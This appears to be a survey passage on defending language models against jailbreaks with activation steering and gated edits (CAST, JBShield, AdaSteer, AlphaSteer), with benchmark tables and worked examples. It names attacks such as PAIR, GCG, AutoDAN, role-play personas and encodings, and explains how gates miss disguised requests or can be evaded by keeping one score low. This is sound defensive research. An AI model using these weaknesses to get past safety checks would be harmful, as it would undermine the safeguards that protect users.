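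The table shows safety scores out of 100, with utility in brackets. CC-Delta and CAA use settings chosen to keep utility loss within 10%.

| Model | No defense | Self-Reminder | CC-Delta | CAA | Circuit breakers | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 (74.2) | 60.1 (74.8) | 63.3 (70.7) | 60.4 (70.5) | 83.2 (34.6) | 91.3 (65.5) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 (84.4) | 63.8 (84.2) | 70.5 (80.5) | 70.1 (80.7) | 87.4 (36.8) | 99.3 (60.8) |
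| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 (84.2) | 77.3 (84.2) | 74.1 (80.3) | 67.4 (84.2) | 74.3 (84.4) | 99.8 (35.9) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 (84.7) | 64.1 (85.1) | 70.4 (79.5) | 57.3 (80.8) | 86.2 (50.7) | 79.5 (83.1) |

CC-Delta beat CAA by a wide margin on Qwen but practically tied with it on Gemma 2 9B. The Llama result is harder to interpret because CAA's utility did not fall at all. CAA's only setting is its strength, and the next value up may have exceeded the limit on utility loss. CC-Delta can also vary the number of features, which lets it get closer to any given limit. Some of its advantage at a fixed loss could come from this finer control.

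Two simpler defenses also did well. Self-Reminder, which changes only the prompt, was safer than CC-Delta on Llama and reduced utility by at most a fraction of a point on each of the four models. Screening prompts with OpenAI's moderation service raised safety to between 78.9 and 84.3, higher than CC-Delta on all four models. This comparison somewhat favors the moderation service because it assumes the filter never blocks a harmless prompt.

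LAT was safer than CC-Delta on every model at this limit, and on Qwen it also kept more utility. On Gemma 2 2B it gained 37.4 points of safety and lost 8.7 points of utility, but on Llama it lost more than half of the utility. Even with no limit on the loss, CC-Delta did not quite match LAT's safety on Gemma 2 9B or Llama, and it ended with lower utility on both.

The utility score is probably unfair to circuit breakers. On Qwen, they reduced fluency from 99.8 to 1.9 but IFEval only from 80.2 to 77.0. A model that always wrote gibberish could not follow that many instructions, so the low fluency score must come largely from answers to harmful prompts, where circuit breakers are meant to disrupt the text.

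CC-Delta's own losses were mostly in instruction following. At the 10% limit, IFEval fell by 6.8 to 9.4 points, while MMLU fell by at most 2.6. IFEval kept falling as safety rose. With no limit, safety reached about 99 on all four models, but IFEval dropped to between 24 and 30 and most of the text became unreadable. MMLU fell much less in three of the models, so a defender who checked only MMLU could easily miss the damage.

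Strong protection often required tens to hundreds of features, which may be why clamping one or two features worked so poorly for O'Brien and colleagues, who had to steer very strongly along a single direction. Across 13 SAEs for Gemma models, neither sparsity nor reconstruction accuracy reliably predicted how well CC-Delta worked. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that steering worked with both sparser and less sparse SAEs.

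### Held-out attacks and PAIR

CC-Delta selected its features using five of the six wrapper attacks, leaving one wrapper attack and all six rewriting attacks for testing. On these held-out attacks, it balanced safety and utility better than CAA on every model, most clearly on Llama. On the attacks used for selection, CAA was better on Gemma 2 9B. The features therefore seem to capture something that the held-out jailbreaks share with those used for selection.

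PAIR is a harder test because it adapts to the model's answers, for up to 20 turns. It reduced the safety of the undefended models to around 20. At the 10% limit, CC-Delta raised this only to between 25.2 and 36.4, slightly less than the moderation service achieved. It pulled ahead when the researchers allowed a loss of up to 50%:

| Model | No defense | CC-Delta | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.0 (74.1) | 92.9 (47.9) | 93.9 (40.3) |
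| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 (84.6) | 77.2 (63.4) | 39.3 (63.4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 (84.5) | 88.8 (63.9) | 40.2 (59.5) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3 (84.8) | 89.4 (59.1) | 62.3 (61.4) |

The figures for Gemma 2 9B are the best evidence for choosing the vector with an SAE. Both edits left utility at 63.4, so finer control can't explain why CC-Delta was almost twice as safe. But few operators would accept losing that much utility on every request, and CC-Delta has no gate to limit the edit to attacks.

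### Suppressing harmful features as well

In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that strengthening refusal is not enough while the features that support a harmful answer remain active. They tested this on 900 harmful requests hidden inside plausible tasks, such as a question about money laundering presented as help with a film's crowdfunding campaign. Without steering, Qwen3.5-4B-Base gave harmful answers to 90.3% of them. Their version of O'Brien and colleagues' method reduced this to 65.0%, but the model refused only 2.3% of the requests, and 19.0% of its outputs were degenerate text.

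REINS makes two edits. For the first, it lets the model begin an answer without steering, finds the features that contribute most to that opening, and sets them to zero for the final answer. For the second, it raises a fixed set of refusal features during the first few tokens. Together, the edits reduced harmful answers to 26.3% and produced coherent refusals 63.7% of the time. The suppressed features differ between prompts, so REINS, unlike CC-Delta, can't be reduced to one precomputed vector.

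These results come from a model without chat or safety training, and Ding and colleagues had revised the test prompts until it answered most of them. The results may not carry over to a safety-trained model, which already refuses many such requests. REINS also lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 50.0% to 45.4% when applied to every prompt. Adding a gate restored the score to 49.9%, while harmful answers rose by only 0.4 points.

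## Detecting a jailbreak before editing

The gate in REINS restored almost all of the lost MMLU-Pro score because ordinary test questions no longer triggered the edit. A gate also makes much stronger edits practical, since most harmless prompts never receive them. How well a gate works in real use depends on how often it misfires and how rare attacks are.

### Why a 1% false-alarm rate can be high

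Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and that a gate catches 95% of attacks and misfires on 1% of harmless prompts. Out of 100,000 prompts:

| | Attacks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Edited | 95 | 999 |
| Left alone | 5 | 98,901 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

The gate edits about ten harmless prompts for each attack, and only 9% of the prompts it edits are attacks. This is still far better than an edit that is always on, which would change all 99,900 harmless prompts. In general,

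harmless prompts edited per attack caught = f(1 − p) / (t · p)

where p is the share of prompts that are attacks, t is the share of attacks the gate catches and f is the share of harmless prompts on which it misfires. When attacks are rare, f matters much more than t. Halving f halves the ratio, while raising t from 95% to 99% barely changes it.

The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If one prompt in ten were an attack, the same gate would edit about one harmless prompt for every ten attacks it caught.

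Researchers usually test gates on roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, and many of them report an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × attacks caught / (2 × attacks caught + false alarms + missed attacks)

A perfect gate has an F1 score of 1. The gate in the example would score 0.97 on a balanced test and 0.16 on the 100,000 prompts above, although its error rates are the same. A gate with a high F1 score on a balanced test can therefore still edit more harmless prompts than attacks in use.

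### CAST

Conditional activation steering (CAST), the early gate described in the first section, uses a condition vector c to determine whether to edit and a refusal vector v to make the edit.

To find the condition vector, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful requests in 45 categories, such as insults and stereotypes, and paired them with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They averaged the hidden states over all tokens of each prompt, subtracted the overall mean and took the first principal component at each layer. They computed the refusal vector from 100 ordinary instructions, each followed by the opening of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me"). For this vector, they recorded the hidden states only at the added words, so that v would represent refusing rather than the topic of the request.

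The test compares the hidden state h with its projection onto c, which is the part of h that lies along c:

s = cos(h, proj_c h)

If c = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the projection is (3, 0) and the score is 3/5 = 0.6. A state of (−3, 4) has the projection (−3, 0) and also scores 0.6. The formula therefore measures how much of the state lies along the line through c, but not in which direction it points. (The software also applies tanh to the projection, so this symmetry is only approximate in practice.)

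This may explain why, in the published settings, CAST steers some models when the score is above the threshold and others when it is below. In Hermes 2 Pro, built on Llama 3 8B, CAST checks the score at layer 7 and adds the refusal vector if the score is less than 0.048. In Zephyr, built on Mistral 7B, it checks at layer 2 and adds the vector if the score is more than 0.558. These settings can't be copied from one model to another. A search over layers, thresholds and both directions of comparison picks the combination with the highest F1 score on the training prompts.

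The search considers only the first half of the layers, and the refusal vector usually acts later. In Hermes 2 Pro, CAST adds it at layer 15 and at layers 17 to 24, with a strength of 1.7. CAST checks only once, while processing the prompt. If it detects a harmful prompt, it adds the vector during every later pass through the model, so the edit affects every token of the answer. A prompt judged harmless gets no second check, even if the answer turns harmful.

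### CAST's refusal rates

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and 500 harmless instructions from Alpaca. Each cell shows the refusal rate on harmful requests, followed by the rate on harmless ones.

| Model | No edit | Refusal vector always on | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 96.4% | 90.7% / 2.2% |
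| Danube 3 4B | 46.2% / 0.6% | 77.1% / 46.0% | 69.8% / 1.8% |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1% / 5.2% | 93.3% / 89.6% | 86.2% / 6.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8% / 0.2% | 99.3% / 94.8% | 88.2% / 6.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3% / 1.0% | 98.0% / 91.8% | 83.3% / 2.4% |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8% / 2.4% | 99.1% / 98.6% | 83.3% / 3.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% / 3.0% | 84.4% / 80.6% | 86.7% / 3.2% |

As the always-on column shows, applying the refusal vector at these strengths without the gate would make most of the models refuse nearly every ordinary instruction. With the gate, refusals rise by 6 to 64 points on harmful requests and by at most 6.6 points on harmless ones.

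The gate also misses some harmful requests. In Hermes 2 Pro, refusals fall from 98.0% with the vector always on to 83.3% with the gate, which suggests that the gate missed at least 15% of the harmful requests. In Zephyr, refusals of harmless prompts rise by 6.6 percentage points. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, that increase would mean about 66 additional refusals for every attack. In the larger Qwen model, the increase is 0.2 points, or one prompt out of 500, so the true rate is hard to estimate.

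These are fairly easy conditions for a gate. The harmful training requests were machine-written variations on SORRY-Bench questions, so they closely resembled the test requests in topic and form. The harmless prompts were mostly ordinary tasks, such as giving reasons why robots are useful in manufacturing, and few would trigger any detector. Most importantly for a jailbreak defense, the harmful requests were undisguised, and Lee and colleagues report no test with jailbreaks. Later researchers have used CAST as a baseline defense against jailbreaks.

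The way they counted refusals may also have raised the refusal rates on harmful requests. They counted an answer as a refusal if a classifier labeled it as one or if it contained any word or phrase from a list that included "harmful", "illegal" and "violence". A model that complied with a request for a violent story could easily use one of these words.

### Combining conditions

An operator can also give CAST several condition vectors and join them with logical rules. Lee and colleagues built vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, crime planning and health advice, then combined them in rules such as "if hate speech or legal opinion, refuse". This makes the gate easy to adapt to a particular service, but each condition joined by "or" can add false alarms. If five conditions each misfired independently on 1% of harmless prompts, at least one would misfire on 4.9% of them.

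Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except the chosen topic. To build a health assistant, for example, developers need a good description of health questions but no list of everything to refuse. The reversed rule also raised refusals on four kinds of requests that Lee and colleagues had left out of training: gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware. It worked better when the permitted topic was very different from the others. Hate speech was easier to isolate than legal opinions, presumably because legal questions overlap more with ordinary ones.

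### JBShield's two concepts

A gate trained on plain harmful requests may fail when a jailbreak changes the form of the request. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), a defense from a group led by Wuhan University, is designed to avoid this by checking separately for the harmful content, called the toxic concept, and the jailbreak, called the jailbreak concept.

Both concept directions come from differences between hidden states at the last token of the prompt. For the toxic concept, the researchers randomly pair harmful prompts with harmless ones, subtract the harmless state from the harmful one in each pair, and stack the differences as rows of a matrix. Singular value decomposition, a technique closely related to PCA, then finds the single direction that accounts for most of the matrix. For the jailbreak concept, they do the same with jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts. Jailbreak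 Antidote instead runs PCA on a pool of mixed prompts, which makes less use of the labels than always subtracting in the same order.

JBShield calculates each direction at the layer where the two groups of prompts have the lowest average cosine similarity. It also edits at these two layers, although the best layer for reading a signal may not be the best one for editing.

To see what the directions represent, Zhang and colleagues compared them with the vectors the model uses to score output tokens. In Mistral 7B, the toxic direction from plain harmful prompts matches words such as "caution" and "warning". The jailbreak direction from PAIR matches "yes" and "sure", and the one from AutoDAN matches "character" and "persona". The jailbreak direction from Base64, an attack that encodes the request as a string of letters and digits, matches "decode".

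They then calculated toxic directions from the difference between jailbreaks and harmless prompts, and many of these directions also matched words of warning. They conclude that the model still recognizes the harm in a jailbreak, but that the jailbreak concept overrides that recognition. This fits Jiachen Zhao and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks can suppress refusal without hiding the harm from the model.

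The word lists are at best suggestive. AutoDAN's toxic direction in Mistral matches "character" and "persona" as well as "caution", so it also reflects the role-play wrapper. The list for Puzzler, an attack that hides the request behind a series of clues, contains no obvious warning words. A difference between jailbreaks and harmless prompts includes everything that distinguishes the two groups, not only harm.

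### Why both tests must pass

For a new prompt with hidden state h, JBShield calculates

toxic score = cos(h − b, vₜ)

jailbreak score = cos(h − a, vⱼ)

Here b is the average state of harmless prompts, a is the average state of plain harmful prompts, and vₜ and vⱼ are the two concept directions. JBShield flags the prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds.

Suppose both concepts use the same layer, with b = (1, 1), a = (5, 1), vₜ = (1, 0), vⱼ = (0, 1) and thresholds of 0.5:

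| Prompt | Hidden state | Toxic score | Jailbreak score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (6, 1) | 1.00 | 0.00 | No |
| Harmless request in a role play | (1, 5) | 0.00 | 0.71 | No |
| Jailbreak | (4, 5) | 0.60 | 0.97 | Yes |

Only the jailbreak needs an edit, because the model should already refuse the plain harmful request and answer the harmless role play normally. Requiring both signals should therefore reduce false alarms, but an attack can escape detection by keeping either score below its threshold. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) later presented an attack built around this weakness.

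Each threshold is the value that best separates two groups of calibration prompts by Youden's J statistic, the share of one group above the threshold minus the share of the other. J gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight, which is a poor fit for rare attacks. A looser threshold that caught another 2% of attacks and misfired on another 1% of harmless prompts would raise J, but in the earlier example that would mean catching two more attacks and editing 999 more harmless prompts.

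The jailbreak threshold is also calibrated only on jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts, which doesn't ensure that harmless prompts fall below it. Harmless prompts therefore depend mainly on the toxic test for protection.

### How JBShield edits a flagged prompt

Once JBShield has flagged a prompt, it makes one edit at each of the two chosen layers:

h′ = h + δₜvₜ  (strengthen the toxic concept)

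h′ = h − δⱼvⱼ  (weaken the jailbreak concept)

The strength δₜ is the average distance along vₜ between harmful and harmless calibration prompts, and δⱼ is the average distance along vⱼ between jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts in the same set. If both are 4 in the example, the edit moves the jailbreak from (4, 5) to (8, 1), where it looks like an especially harmful request with no jailbreak. A safety-trained model would probably refuse it.

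Setting the strength this way avoids the trial and error that most steering methods need. But both numbers are averages, so every flagged prompt gets the same adjustment, however strong its jailbreak signal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest varying the strength as the model generates its answer.

### JBShield's detection results

Zhang and colleagues tested five models against nine attacks. The attacks were GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, Puzzler, Base64, jailbreaks that users had shared online, translation into Zulu, DrAttack, which breaks up the request, and a template combined with a random search for a suffix. Detection averaged an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for Llama Guard, a separate model trained to recognize harmful content.

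JBShield had an important advantage in this comparison. For each attack, Zhang and colleagues calibrated it on 30 harmless prompts, 30 harmful prompts and 30 jailbreaks made by that attack, whereas Llama Guard had no such examples. Derya and Sunar point out that this calibration assumes the defender knows which kind of attack is coming.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Mistral by calibrating on one attack and testing on another. The F1 score stayed above 0.86 in most cases, but on Puzzler it fell below 0.2, even though accuracy was around 0.75. A test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts couldn't produce both figures, but one with far more harmless prompts could. For example, a gate that caught all 20 attacks among 840 prompts but wrongly flagged a quarter of the other 820 would have an accuracy of 0.76 and an F1 score of 0.16. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues'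 explanation that false alarms caused the low score.

Two other tests measured false alarms directly. One used OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. The other took 850 AutoDAN jailbreaks and replaced the harmful request in each with a harmless one. The table gives the share of prompts JBShield flagged in each test and the average ASR for the nine attacks.

| Model | OR-Bench prompts flagged | Harmless AutoDAN prompts flagged | ASR, no defense | ASR, JBShield |
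|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6% | 81% | 77% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B | 4% | 9% | 69% | 3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0% | 81% | 64% | under 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 3% | 44% | under 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 7% | 49% | under 1% |

The OR-Bench results are good, especially for such difficult prompts. But if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack and all harmless prompts were this difficult, Mistral's 6% false-alarm rate would mean about 60 false alarms per attack. Most harmless prompts are easier, so the real number should be lower.

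The AutoDAN results are a more serious problem for the two-concept explanation. In Mistral and Vicuna 13B, the toxicity test was positive for about four in five harmless prompts placed in AutoDAN templates, so it must have been responding largely to the template. Few people would put an innocent question in such a template, but some ordinary role play might trigger the test in the same way. The detector flagged none of the OR-Bench prompts in Vicuna 13B, so testing for false alarms on OR-Bench alone would have missed this weakness.

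### JBShield's effect on attacks

Across the five models, the average ASR fell from 61% to under 3%. The four models other than Mistral were almost fully protected, but on Mistral, GCG still succeeded 36% of the time and the jailbreaks shared online 24%. Zhang and colleagues used up to 50 prompts per attack. For GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, DrAttack and the random search, they generated new prompts against the defended model, which is a harder test than replaying old ones.

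Both edits seem to contribute, since the average ASR rose to 12% without the toxic edit and to 13% without the jailbreak edit. But the effect varied a great deal. In Mistral, Puzzler never succeeded against both edits together but always succeeded when either was missing. In the same model, GCG had a higher ASR with both edits (36%) than with either alone (20%). With so few prompts, some of that difference could be chance, but it suggests that using both edits is not always better than using one.

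The defense stopped more PAIR attacks on Llama 3 than its gate's detection accuracy would suggest. That accuracy was 0.77, which suggests that the gate missed about 23% of the prompts. PAIR succeeded 30% of the time without a defense, so three or four of 50 attacks should have got through, but none did. The missed prompts may have been ones that would have failed anyway.

Alternatively, the edits may not depend on the combined test. Zhang and colleagues describe them as a response to a detected jailbreak, but Derya and Sunar describe two independent edits, each made when its own concept is detected. An attack that passes only one test would then still trigger one of the two edits. A harmless role play that passes only the jailbreak test would also trigger an edit, so the false-alarm rates in the table would underestimate how often JBShield changes a harmless prompt.

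### Advance knowledge, missed attacks and false alarms

CAST needs thousands of harmful requests but no jailbreaks, so a defender can prepare it before anyone has invented a particular attack. The original tests did not measure whether its condition vector still detects a harmful request inside a jailbreak. JBShield needs only 90 prompts, but a third of them must be jailbreaks, preferably from the attack the defender expects. A defender can't collect these for a secret attack, though it is easy to do so for a published one. The results with mismatched attacks suggest that the calibration often carries over to other attacks, but with a risk of more false alarms.

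The gate in FGAS, which Luo, Wei and Zhao presented in 2026, monitors feed-forward outputs instead of the hidden state. These outputs are the updates that individual MLPs add to the hidden state.

When CAST's gate misses an attack, the outcome depends on the model's original safety training, so misses matter most for models that rarely refuse on their own. Hermes 2 Pro refused only 19.3% of plain harmful requests without an edit, so it probably answered most of the harmful requests that the gate missed. JBShield also relies on the model's original training after a miss if both of its edits depend on the combined test. Without a defense, jailbreaks succeeded 77% of the time on average against Mistral and 44% against Llama 2.

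When CAST wrongly flags a harmless prompt, the model usually refuses it, because the vector is strong enough to make most models decline almost anything. An operator could get nearly the same result by using the gate as a filter and returning a stock refusal. The main difference is that the edit lets the model phrase the refusal itself.

The case for editing rather than blocking is stronger for JBShield. Zhang and colleagues want the model to give a safe answer that addresses the request, and an edit of limited size might still leave a wrongly flagged user with a useful answer. They measured how often the gate misfired on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but did not report how the model answered those prompts after the edit. MMLU scores fell by less than 2%, but this is weak evidence that edited answers stay useful, because plain exam questions should rarely trigger the gate.

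## Setting the strength of the edit for each prompt

CAST adds its refusal vector at full strength or not at all, so a harmless prompt just past the threshold gets the same edit as an obvious attack. If the strength varies with the prompt, doubtful prompts get a weak edit, and the model may still answer them. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer both vary the strength this way but calculate it very differently.

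### AdaSteer's two directions

Zhao and colleagues based AdaSteer on a comparison of how hard different jailbreaks are to stop. They steered prompts from each attack toward refusal and recorded the strength at which the model refused. The required strength increased almost linearly with how far a prompt lay toward the answering side.

This relationship can't set the strength by itself, because harmless prompts can also lie far toward the answering side. AdaSteer therefore uses two directions, both computed as differences in means at the last token:

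dᵣ = (mean state on refused harmful prompts) − (mean state on answered harmful prompts)

dₕ = (mean state on answered harmless prompts) − (mean state on answered harmful prompts)

The model answers both groups of prompts used to compute dₕ, so the difference between the groups should reflect harmfulness rather than refusal. Zhao and colleagues call dₕ the harmfulness direction, although it points toward the harmless prompts.

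The position of a new prompt on each direction is

pᵣ = (h − m) · dᵣ

pₕ = (h − m) · dₕ

where m is the mean state on answered harmful prompts. A low pᵣ means that the model is inclined to answer, and a low pₕ means that the prompt looks harmful. A typical jailbreak should be low on both.

The method needs very few examples. Zhao and colleagues used 15 answered harmful prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, 13 for Qwen2.5 7B and only 5 for Gemma 2 9B. For each model, they used equal numbers of the other two kinds. An average of five states must be a noisy estimate in a space with thousands of dimensions, so it is somewhat surprising that the directions work as well as they do.

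### Two rules and one edit

Each position determines a strength through a linear rule:

αᵣ = wᵣpᵣ + bᵣ  (toward refusal)

αₕ = wₕpₕ + bₕ  (toward compliance)

To fit the refusal rule, Zhao and colleagues took harmful prompts that the model answered, steered each with increasing strength until the model refused, and fitted a line to the positions and strengths. For the compliance rule, they took harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused and found the strength at which it answered them. They call the fit logistic regression, but the published rules are straight lines. They then adjusted both rules on a validation set that included four popular role-play jailbreaks, and set upper and lower limits on each strength.

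The combined edit is

h′ = h + αᵣdᵣ + αₕvₕ

vₕ = dᵣ(dᵣ · dₕ)

If a positive αₕ does not make the model more compliant, AdaSteer reverses the sign of vₕ. Since dᵣ · dₕ is a single number, vₕ lies on the same line as dᵣ. AdaSteer therefore measures a prompt along two directions but, if the published formula is accurate, edits each layer along only one. The harmfulness direction improves the estimate of how far to move.

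The average positions and strengths for Llama 3.1 8B show how the rules treat different prompts. The averages cover prompts that the undefended model answered.

| Prompts | Refusal position pᵣ | Strength toward refusal αᵣ | Harmfulness position pₕ | Strength toward compliance αₕ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN jailbreaks | −74.84 | 0.22 | −17.36 | 0.03 |
| GCG jailbreaks | −26.36 | 0.08 | −17.01 | 0.01 |
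| AlpacaEval (everyday instructions) | −50.96 | 0.09 | 5.98 | 0.22 |
| XSTest (harmless but dangerous-sounding) | −40.65 | 0.08 | 18.36 | 0.32 |

For this model, wᵣ = −0.02 and bᵣ = −1.2, and αᵣ must stay between 0.08 and 0.22. At the average AutoDAN position, the rule gives −0.02 × (−74.84) − 1.2 = 0.30, which the upper limit reduces to 0.22. At the average AlpacaEval position, it gives −0.18, which the lower limit raises to 0.08. The published average is 0.09, presumably because a few prompts had values above the minimum.

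AutoDAN prompts get a strong push toward refusal and almost no push toward compliance. AlpacaEval prompts get a weaker push toward refusal and a much larger αₕ to offset it. The two strengths multiply vectors of different lengths, so a strength of 0.22 toward compliance does not necessarily outweigh one of 0.09 toward refusal.

Because of the limits, the refusal strength varies only in the narrow band between positions −71, where it reaches 0.22, and −64, where it reaches 0.08. Outside that band it stays at one of those two values, so the rule is less gradual than it sounds. GCG prompts even get a slightly weaker push toward refusal than everyday instructions do. The two differ mainly in the compliance term, which is 0.01 for GCG prompts and 0.22 for everyday instructions.

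The published compliance rule fits the averages less well. It caps the strength at 0.25 for Llama, but the average strength for XSTest is 0.32, so at least one of the published numbers seems to be wrong.

In Qwen2.5, the harmfulness direction does not work as the theory predicts. AutoDAN prompts have an average pₕ of 48.74 and AlpacaEval prompts 39.93, so the jailbreaks look more harmless than the everyday instructions. The fitted slope wₕ is negative, which reverses the intended rule. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the direction separates prompts poorly in this model and attribute AdaSteer's good results on the model to tuning on the validation set.

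### AdaSteer against fixed and gated edits

Zhao and colleagues tested seven attacks based on requests from AdvBench: AutoDAN, GCG, AIM (a popular prompt that gives the model an amoral persona), ciphers, encodings such as Base64, translation into rarely used languages, and ReNeLLM, which hides the request in a task such as editing code. The table gives the average DSR in percent. Surgical is a fixed edit designed to cause fewer false refusals, and InferAligner is another gated method.

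| Defense | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.14 | 41.43 | 30.29 |
| AdaSteer | 91.86 | 91.71 | 85.86 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 76.57 | 69.57 | 41.57 |
| Surgical | 75.71 | 40.00 | 79.00 |
| InferAligner | 71.86 | 65.86 | 70.71 |
| CAST | 63.43 | 42.00 | 34.14 |

AdaSteer's main advantage was consistency. Each of the other defenses failed badly against at least one attack on every model, while AdaSteer's lowest score for any attack was 75%, against ciphers on Gemma. CAST barely improved on the undefended Qwen and Gemma models, which suggests that a gate trained on plain harmful requests misses many jailbreaks.

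The figure of 38.14 for the undefended Llama model is wrong. The model's seven published scores average 44.57, so AdaSteer's gain is about 47 points rather than 54.

AdaSteer had little effect on harmless requests. The rate of full compliance on XSTest and a similar collection, OKTest, rose from 94.40% to 97.85% on Llama and from 86.25% to 92.80% on Gemma, but fell from 95.00% to 91.10% on Qwen. The gains on Llama and Gemma are plausible because the compliance term can also correct the original model's false refusals. AlpacaEval win rates against the undefended models stayed between 48.28% and 50.01%.

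Zhao and colleagues ran all the rival defenses themselves. They varied the settings of Jailbreak Antidote and Surgical on Llama and found that both traded off safety against performance on harmless prompts. But Jailbreak Antidote gained 23.6 points on Gemma 2 9B in Shen and colleagues' tests and only 11.3 in Zhao and colleagues'. Different attacks or less careful tuning could explain the difference.

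The scoring also favors defenses that produce clear refusals. The judge, GPT-4o, classified answers by whether they explicitly rejected the question, so a garbled but harmless reply counted as a successful attack. This matters most for ciphers, which a model may fail to decode. All three undefended models had a 0% DSR on ciphers, but some of their replies may have been harmless.

*FineSteer* (2026) provides some support for prompt-dependent steering. It builds a new vector for each prompt and stopped every AIM, AutoDAN and GCG attack on three models. In its tests, Jailbreak Antidote and Surgical performed poorly against ciphers and ReNeLLM.

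### Removing each direction

The ablation removes one steering vector at a time. Each cell lists the average DSR, the average compliance rate on XSTest and OKTest, and the AlpacaEval win rate, in that order.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdaSteer | 91.86 / 97.85 / 50.01 | 91.71 / 91.10 / 48.36 | 85.86 / 92.80 / 48.28 |
| No refusal vector | 39.57 / 98.55 / 50.70 | 46.00 / 96.55 / 48.82 | 56.57 / 88.65 / 49.99 |
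| No compliance vector | 91.57 / 74.35 / 45.72 | 92.86 / 79.60 / 36.37 | 92.14 / 90.15 / 33.08 |
| Reversed refusal vector in place of compliance vector | 92.14 / 95.20 / 47.02 | 87.43 / 90.55 / 48.05 | 91.43 / 96.60 / 46.00 |

Without the refusal vector, most of the protection disappears. Gemma keeps some because its compliance strengths are negative for jailbreaks, so the compliance vector weakly pushes the model toward refusal. Without the compliance vector, the DSR is about the same or higher, but full compliance with harmless prompts falls, by more than 23 points on Llama.

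The last row fits the observation that both vectors lie on one line. Replacing the compliance vector with a reversed refusal vector changes the results only moderately and improves two of the three scores on Gemma. Zhao and colleagues stress the loss in win rate, which is at most 3 points. Measuring harmfulness seems to matter more than which vector offsets the refusal.

AdaSteer also worked on two other sizes of Qwen2.5. Average DSR rose from 23.86% to 80.29% on the 3B model and from 59.57% to 93.71% on the 14B model, though the 3B model's win rate fell to 45.72%.

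### AlphaSteer's matrix

AdaSteer gives harmless prompts two pushes that should roughly cancel. Sheng and colleagues designed AlphaSteer to give them no push at all, by multiplying the hidden state by a learned matrix M:

h′ = h + αMh

The goal is for Mh to be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector r for malicious ones. As in AdaSteer, r is the difference between the mean states on harmful prompts that the model refused and those that it answered.

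To protect harmless prompts, they restrict M to directions that harmless hidden states do not use. Let B be a matrix whose columns are the last-token states of the sampled harmless prompts. A direction x is in the null space of B if x · b = 0 for every column b, meaning that none of the sampled states extends along x. The construction has four steps:

1. Compute BBᵀ. In Llama 3.1 8B this matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, however many prompts are in the sample.
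2. Find its eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. For an eigenvector x of length 1, the eigenvalue is the sum of (x · b)² over all the sampled states. An eigenvalue of zero therefore means that x is in the null space.
3. Put the eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues into a matrix U and compute P = UUᵀ. Multiplying a state by P keeps its component in the null space and removes the rest.
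4. Write M = NP, where N is still to be learned.

Because PB = 0, the product MB = NPB is also 0 for any N. The learning step can then focus on malicious prompts without changing the sampled harmless states.

For that step, let the columns of A be the states of 2,000 malicious prompts, and let R contain one copy of r for each. Sheng and colleagues choose N to minimize

‖NPA − R‖² + ρ‖NP‖²

The first term rewards edits close to r. The second penalizes large entries, which helps prevent overfitting, and ρ sets the balance. This is regularized least squares, and it has an exact solution:

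N = RAᵀP(PAAᵀP + ρP)⁺

The sign ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when a matrix has none. It is needed here because P has removed some directions. The defender can calculate M in advance without training a network by gradient descent.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the sampled harmless states are (2, 0) and (5, 0). They use only the first dimension, so the null space is the second, and P turns any state (a, b) into (0, b). Let the one malicious state be (3, 2) and the refusal vector r = (4, 2). P turns the malicious state into (0, 2), and with ρ = 0, N has to turn (0, 2) into (4, 2). The result is that M maps (a, b) to (2b, b). With α = 1:

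| Prompt | Hidden state | Edit Mh | Edited state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled harmless prompt | (5, 0) | (0, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Sampled malicious prompt | (3, 2) | (4, 2) | (7, 4) |
| Unusual harmless prompt | (5, 1) | (2, 1) | (7, 2) |
| Jailbreak that resembles a harmless prompt | (6, 0) | (0, 0) | (6, 0) |

With ρ = 1, the penalty would shrink the malicious prompt's edit to 80% of r.

Every edit in the table is a multiple of r, and the same is true in the full method. All the columns of R are identical, so the solution always has the form M = rwᵀ for some vector w, and the edit becomes

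h′ = h + α(w · h)r

In the example, w = (0, 0.5). AlphaSteer's matrix edit amounts to adding a fixed refusal vector with a strength, w · h, that depends linearly on the hidden state h. AdaSteer has nearly the same form but limits the strength. AlphaSteer's formula does not, so w · h can be negative. A state of (5, −1) would get an edit of (−2, −1), which pushes the model away from refusal.

### AlphaSteer's results

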